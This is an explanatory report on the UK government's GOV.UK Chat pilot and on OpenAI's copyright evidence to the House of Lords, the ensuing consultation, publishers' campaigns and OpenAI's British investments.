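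The department responsible told National Technology News that the chatbot's responses to Neidle's questions had been appropriate (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). Ian Murray, then the digital government minister, had told The Times that the tool was "much more accurate than the human context". The published pilots do not support that comparison, because helpline staff were not asked the same questions.

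Ministers had faced the question in Parliament too. In an answer of 9 March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed to user testing, independent evaluation and the exclusive use of GOV.UK guidance. She added that the system had blocked every attempt to get round its safeguards in the October pilot. That result is reassuring about deliberate misuse, but it has little bearing on whether the system answers good-faith questions correctly.

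Which? explained that taxpayers who follow a wrong answer from the chatbot must still pay what they owe, and possibly a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in narrow circumstances, but a user would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on a tool with repeated reminders to check its answers.

Those who feared for the phone lines were right about the government's intentions. The UK government's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* presented the chatbot as a way to avoid calling, and cited research suggesting that it could deal with up to half of callers' questions. It also promised that helplines would "remain available to those that need it". Before the public announcement, the chatbot was handling about 300 questions a day, while some government call centres took around 100,000 calls, so it could hardly have replaced them.

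The chatbot could not replace them for everyone. The app requires a fairly recent phone, and the Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* reported concern that people who cannot afford one would miss out. Some pilot users also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, which the chatbot cannot access. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to pass such users to a department's staff within the same conversation.

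## OpenAI's copyright evidence to the House of Lords and its expansion in Britain

In early January 2024 The Telegraph reported that OpenAI had told a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, that it would be "impossible" to create services such as ChatGPT without copyrighted works. The Guardian followed up and credited The Telegraph with reporting it first. The beSpacific blog post *OpenAI warns copyright crackdown could doom ChatGPT* reproduces the Telegraph headline and opening paragraphs, according to which OpenAI had warned that a ban on training chatbots with news and books "would doom the development of artificial intelligence".

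The story came out while OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors that could value it at $100 billion, and just after the New York Times had sued it and Microsoft over the use of the newspaper's articles. In a blog post on 8 January, OpenAI (2024) called the lawsuit "without merit".

### What OpenAI told the committee

Copyright lets the creator of a work decide who may copy it. It affects language models because developers copy text to train them, even though the finished model holds only statistical patterns.

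OpenAI (2024) addressed training on copyrighted works in written evidence dated 5 December 2023. The Lords communications and digital committee, which was holding an inquiry into large language models, had asked for the company's position and for "the options for building models without using copyrighted data". The Telegraph fairly described OpenAI as trying to influence possible laws, but the company was also answering a direct question from the committee.

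OpenAI argued that nobody could train "today's leading AI models" without copyrighted works. Models learn patterns from trillions of words and images, it said, and copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", from photographs and official documents to fragments of code and comments on internet forums. OpenAI wrote that training only on books and drawings from more than a century ago might make for "an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that met people's needs.

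The Telegraph quoted the central sentence accurately, but "doom" was the paper's own word. The headline's "could doom ChatGPT" is a reasonable paraphrase, because OpenAI could not have built ChatGPT in anything like its present form without using any protected works. The word fits the first paragraph less well, because OpenAI did not claim that the development of artificial intelligence as a whole would end. The committee had not proposed a ban, and most of the publishers who gave evidence wanted developers to ask permission and pay, which would leave the works available.

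### Needing protected works and paying for them

OpenAI was right about how much copyright covers. In Britain, copyright arises automatically and generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so it covers even a forum post written this morning. A model trained only on out-of-copyright works would have very little information about modern medicine or the internet.

A copyrighted work can still be available with permission. Most British government documents are copyrighted, for instance, but anyone may reuse many of them under an open licence. OpenAI's list of training data included material licensed from other companies and information from its users and trainers, as well as publicly available online material. Its evidence showed that training a leading model requires copyrighted works. To show that developers must be free to use them without permission or payment, OpenAI would also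 have had to show that licences could not supply enough of them.

*Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords committee's report, sets out conflicting evidence on this point. The IP Federation, an industry group, believed that licensing was "not feasible for large scale AI". A trillion words is a billion articles of 1,000 words each, too many for any company to negotiate over one at a time. The Copyright Licensing Agency replied that collective licences, in which one body grants permission for many owners, already offered a practical way to do it. Some content aggregators reportedly sold access to trillions of words. The committee thought reaching the necessary scale might be difficult and asked the government to help create larger licensed collections.

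The Society of Authors agreed with OpenAI that AI systems depend on creators' works. It told the peers that the systems "would simply collapse" without them, and that technology firms should therefore pay for them. The Financial Times said that developers could have obtained its articles legally but chose not to. Guardian Media Group complained of a "one sided bargain" that gave nothing back. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, feared that AI tools trained on its journalism could make commercially funded reporting impossible.

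In reply, OpenAI pointed to its agreement with the Associated Press and said it expected more such deals. It described them as a way to reach material that was "otherwise inaccessible" and to display content in ways that copyright law would not otherwise allow. OpenAI was willing to pay for a closed archive or for the right to show news in its products, but it did not offer to pay for training on articles that anyone could read online, because it believed that "copyright law does not forbid training".

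OpenAI also let website owners block GPTBot, the program it uses to collect pages, and let artists ask it to leave their images out of training data for future versions of DALL·E, its image generator. Getty Images, a picture agency, objected that copyright requires permission in advance. Publishers' Licensing Services added that models could not easily unlearn material they had already been trained on. DMG Media said publishers hesitated to block a program when they could not tell whether it was collecting pages for AI training or for a search engine that sent them readers.

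Lawyers and developers disagreed about whether training was already illegal. Microsoft compared it to reading and argued that analysing publicly available works needed no licence. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University London, rejected the comparison because developers, unlike people reading for interest, have a commercial purpose. She thought British law's exceptions for temporary copies were narrow and did not cover language models. Dan Conway, head of the Publishers Association, accused developers of infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" and of using pirated books.

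In February 2024 the committee sided with the publishers on fairness. It did not believe it was fair for companies to use protected works commercially "without permission or compensation" and make vast sums from them, though it did not dispute that models needed such works. It also criticised ministers for waiting for the courts, after a Meta executive told it the cases could take a decade or more. The committee wanted the government to prepare legislation if voluntary talks between the two industries had not succeeded by spring 2024.

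### OpenAI's answer to the government's consultation

The government had already changed its position on the question more than once. In 2022 its Intellectual Property Office proposed a broad text and data mining exception, which would have let anyone copy protected works for computer analysis, even commercially, without the owner's permission. Ministers dropped the idea after objections from the creative industries. After a change of government, the new ministers opened another consultation on 17 December 2024. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* lists the consultation's four options: leave the law alone, strengthen copyright, introduce a broad exception, or introduce an exception from which owners could opt out. The government preferred the last option.

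OpenAI wanted the broad exception. Its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) contains the response it submitted on the last day of the consultation. In 2023 the company had presented its own opt-outs as evidence that it led the industry, but now it argued against putting an opt-out into law. It feared that most copyrighted data might become unavailable if owners could reserve their rights easily and collectively. The two positions are compatible, since a voluntary tool that few people use barely restricts a developer. Still, OpenAI was in effect conceding that a great many owners would refuse if refusing were simple.

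Some of its practical objections were stronger. The European Union already had an opt-out but no agreed technical standard for signalling it, so developers struggled to tell which works they could use. OpenAI also argued that only the richest companies could afford a licensing system, and that some of them already owned large stores of data as well as games and television studios. It counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer, but investors valued it at $300 billion that year, so the argument applies better to small start-ups.

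OpenAI suggested that the broad exception should require developers to obtain their copies lawfully, use them only for training, and take reasonable steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works. It said the requirement to obtain copies lawfully would ensure owners received compensation, which is only partly true. A developer would have to buy a novel instead of downloading a pirated copy. But it could lawfully open an article on a free news site without paying, and might owe only the price of a subscription for an article behind a paywall.

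OpenAI argued that such exceptions do little damage, noting that the creative industries had kept growing in the United States and that Japan's music and animation industries had grown since the country adopted an exception in 2019. This growth makes a general collapse look unlikely, but it does not measure how much writers or musicians would have earned if AI companies had paid them. An industry's revenue can also rise while some of the people in it lose work.

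### From the opt-out to no decision

The creative industries had objected to the opt-out for reasons almost opposite to OpenAI's, and they had more influence in Parliament. The House of Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons to try to add protections for copyright owners. One set of amendments, from the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, would have applied British copyright law to AI companies wherever they were based. According to Slaughter and May's *UK Government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the two Houses settled on a compromise. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and ministers promised an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026.

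Twelve days before that deadline, the Lords committee published a second report. According to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026), it called for no broad exception for commercial use, a legal duty on developers to be open about their training data, and the conditions for a working market in licences.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on the day of the deadline. Ministers no longer preferred the opt-out and had ruled out the broad exception that OpenAI wanted, but they chose no other reform. *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, concluded that copying protected works for commercial AI training in Britain would still require a licence.

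The publishers had therefore won the argument over policy but gained little they could use, because British law governs copying in Britain and companies can train elsewhere. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI and intellectual property, had told the Lords inquiry in 2023 that it was "quite straightforward" for someone who meant to infringe copyright to train a model in another jurisdiction. The main British test case supported his point. In December 2023, as Press Gazette reported, a High Court judge allowed Getty Images' claim against the image-generator company Stability AI to go to trial. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

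Copyright owners also struggle to find out whether a developer has used their work. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked Parliament to legally require developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review announced in March, which falls well short of a legal requirement.

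On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture and media committee, sent a letter asking which minister and department were responsible for the policy after a government reorganisation (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She noted that ministers had not yet set out what regulation they intended. She also asked when they would publish the review and open a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which they had planned for the summer.

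### The Telegraph's interest

The Telegraph has a financial interest in this dispute because it sells journalism, which AI companies want to use. It also supported Make It Fair, a campaign against the government's plan that filled the front pages of nearly every national daily in Britain on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. Maher (2025) reported in *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition* that The Telegraph published an editorial backing the campaign and an article by Kidron, who accused ministers of pitting AI against the creative industries and picking a winner.

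A year later the paper joined the Guardian, the BBC, the Financial Times and Sky News in founding a coalition called SPUR, Tobitt (2026) reported in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*. Its members want common technical standards and licences. They also want publishers to keep control of their content and receive "fair value" for it, according to Newsworks' *Guardian and The Telegraph join news coalition for fair AI usage*. Anna Jones, then The Telegraph's chief executive, signed the coalition's open letter.

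The Telegraph's interest has since become more complicated, because OpenAI has been paying its new owner since 2023. The German publisher Axel Springer completed its £575 million purchase of the paper on 30 June 2026 and promised to use AI in the paper's growth, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises ‘AI-powered transformation’ as it completes Telegraph deal*. Axel Springer's agreement with OpenAI lets ChatGPT summarise articles from titles such as Politico and Bild, including articles readers would normally pay for, and lets OpenAI use the publisher's content in training. Cullen and Davalos, in *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, reported that the deal was for three years and worth tens of millions of euros.

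The Telegraph, which reported OpenAI's evidence as a threat, now belongs to one of OpenAI's suppliers. Both relationships are a reason for caution about the paper's wording and its choice of AI stories, but not a reason to distrust the January 2024 story, whose main quotation anyone can check against the published evidence. A reader who saw only the word "doom" might not have guessed that OpenAI was already paying some publishers, or that The Telegraph stood to gain if OpenAI had to pay more of them.

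### Offices, data centres and George Osborne

In its consultation response, OpenAI also argued that companies build large infrastructure where the law clearly supports them, and gave its $500 billion Stargate data-centre project in the United States as an example. It said clear rules in Britain would give AI businesses the certainty they needed to invest billions of pounds, and warned that an opt-out would make it harder for OpenAI to expand its research there. OpenAI had chosen London for its first international office in 2023, partly for the city's researchers and engineers, but its research and engineering staff in Britain was still small in early 2025.

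Ministers courted OpenAI while the copyright question was open. In July 2025 Altman and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. They agreed to explore the use of OpenAI's models in public services and investment in British infrastructure. Ministers hoped for economic growth and cheaper, faster public services. Critics thought the terms vague and worried about what public data the company might get. Eight months later, the memorandum had led to no trials. This weakens the ministers' case more than the critics', though it also means that no public data had passed to OpenAI through such trials. GOV.UK Chat used OpenAI's technology before the memorandum was signed and switched to a rival's model afterwards.

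The largest promise was Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. OpenAI said it would explore using up to 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. It justified the project by saying that some customers, including public bodies, need to keep their data and computing inside the country. In April 2026 OpenAI put the plan on hold, citing energy costs and regulation.

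The government rejected a broad copyright exception a few weeks before the pause, but the timing is only weak evidence that the decision caused it. OpenAI had warned that investment would depend on the law, yet it announced Stargate UK when Britain had no such exception and ministers were already retreating from the opt-out. A data centre that runs finished models for British customers also depends much less on training law than one that trains new models. British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world, which is a sufficient reason to delay an AI data centre.

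In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, to run OpenAI for Countries from London. The company uses this programme to negotiate with governments about data centres and the use of its products. Osborne knows how finance ministries make decisions and can get a meeting with most of them, which is useful to OpenAI and is also what critics of the appointment disliked. The appointment broke no rule, because former ministers must seek advice on such jobs only in their first two years out of office, and Osborne had left nine years earlier. He also works mostly with governments abroad, so his appointment is poor evidence that OpenAI had special influence over British copyright policy. Three months after he was hired, the government ruled out the copyright exception that OpenAI had asked for.
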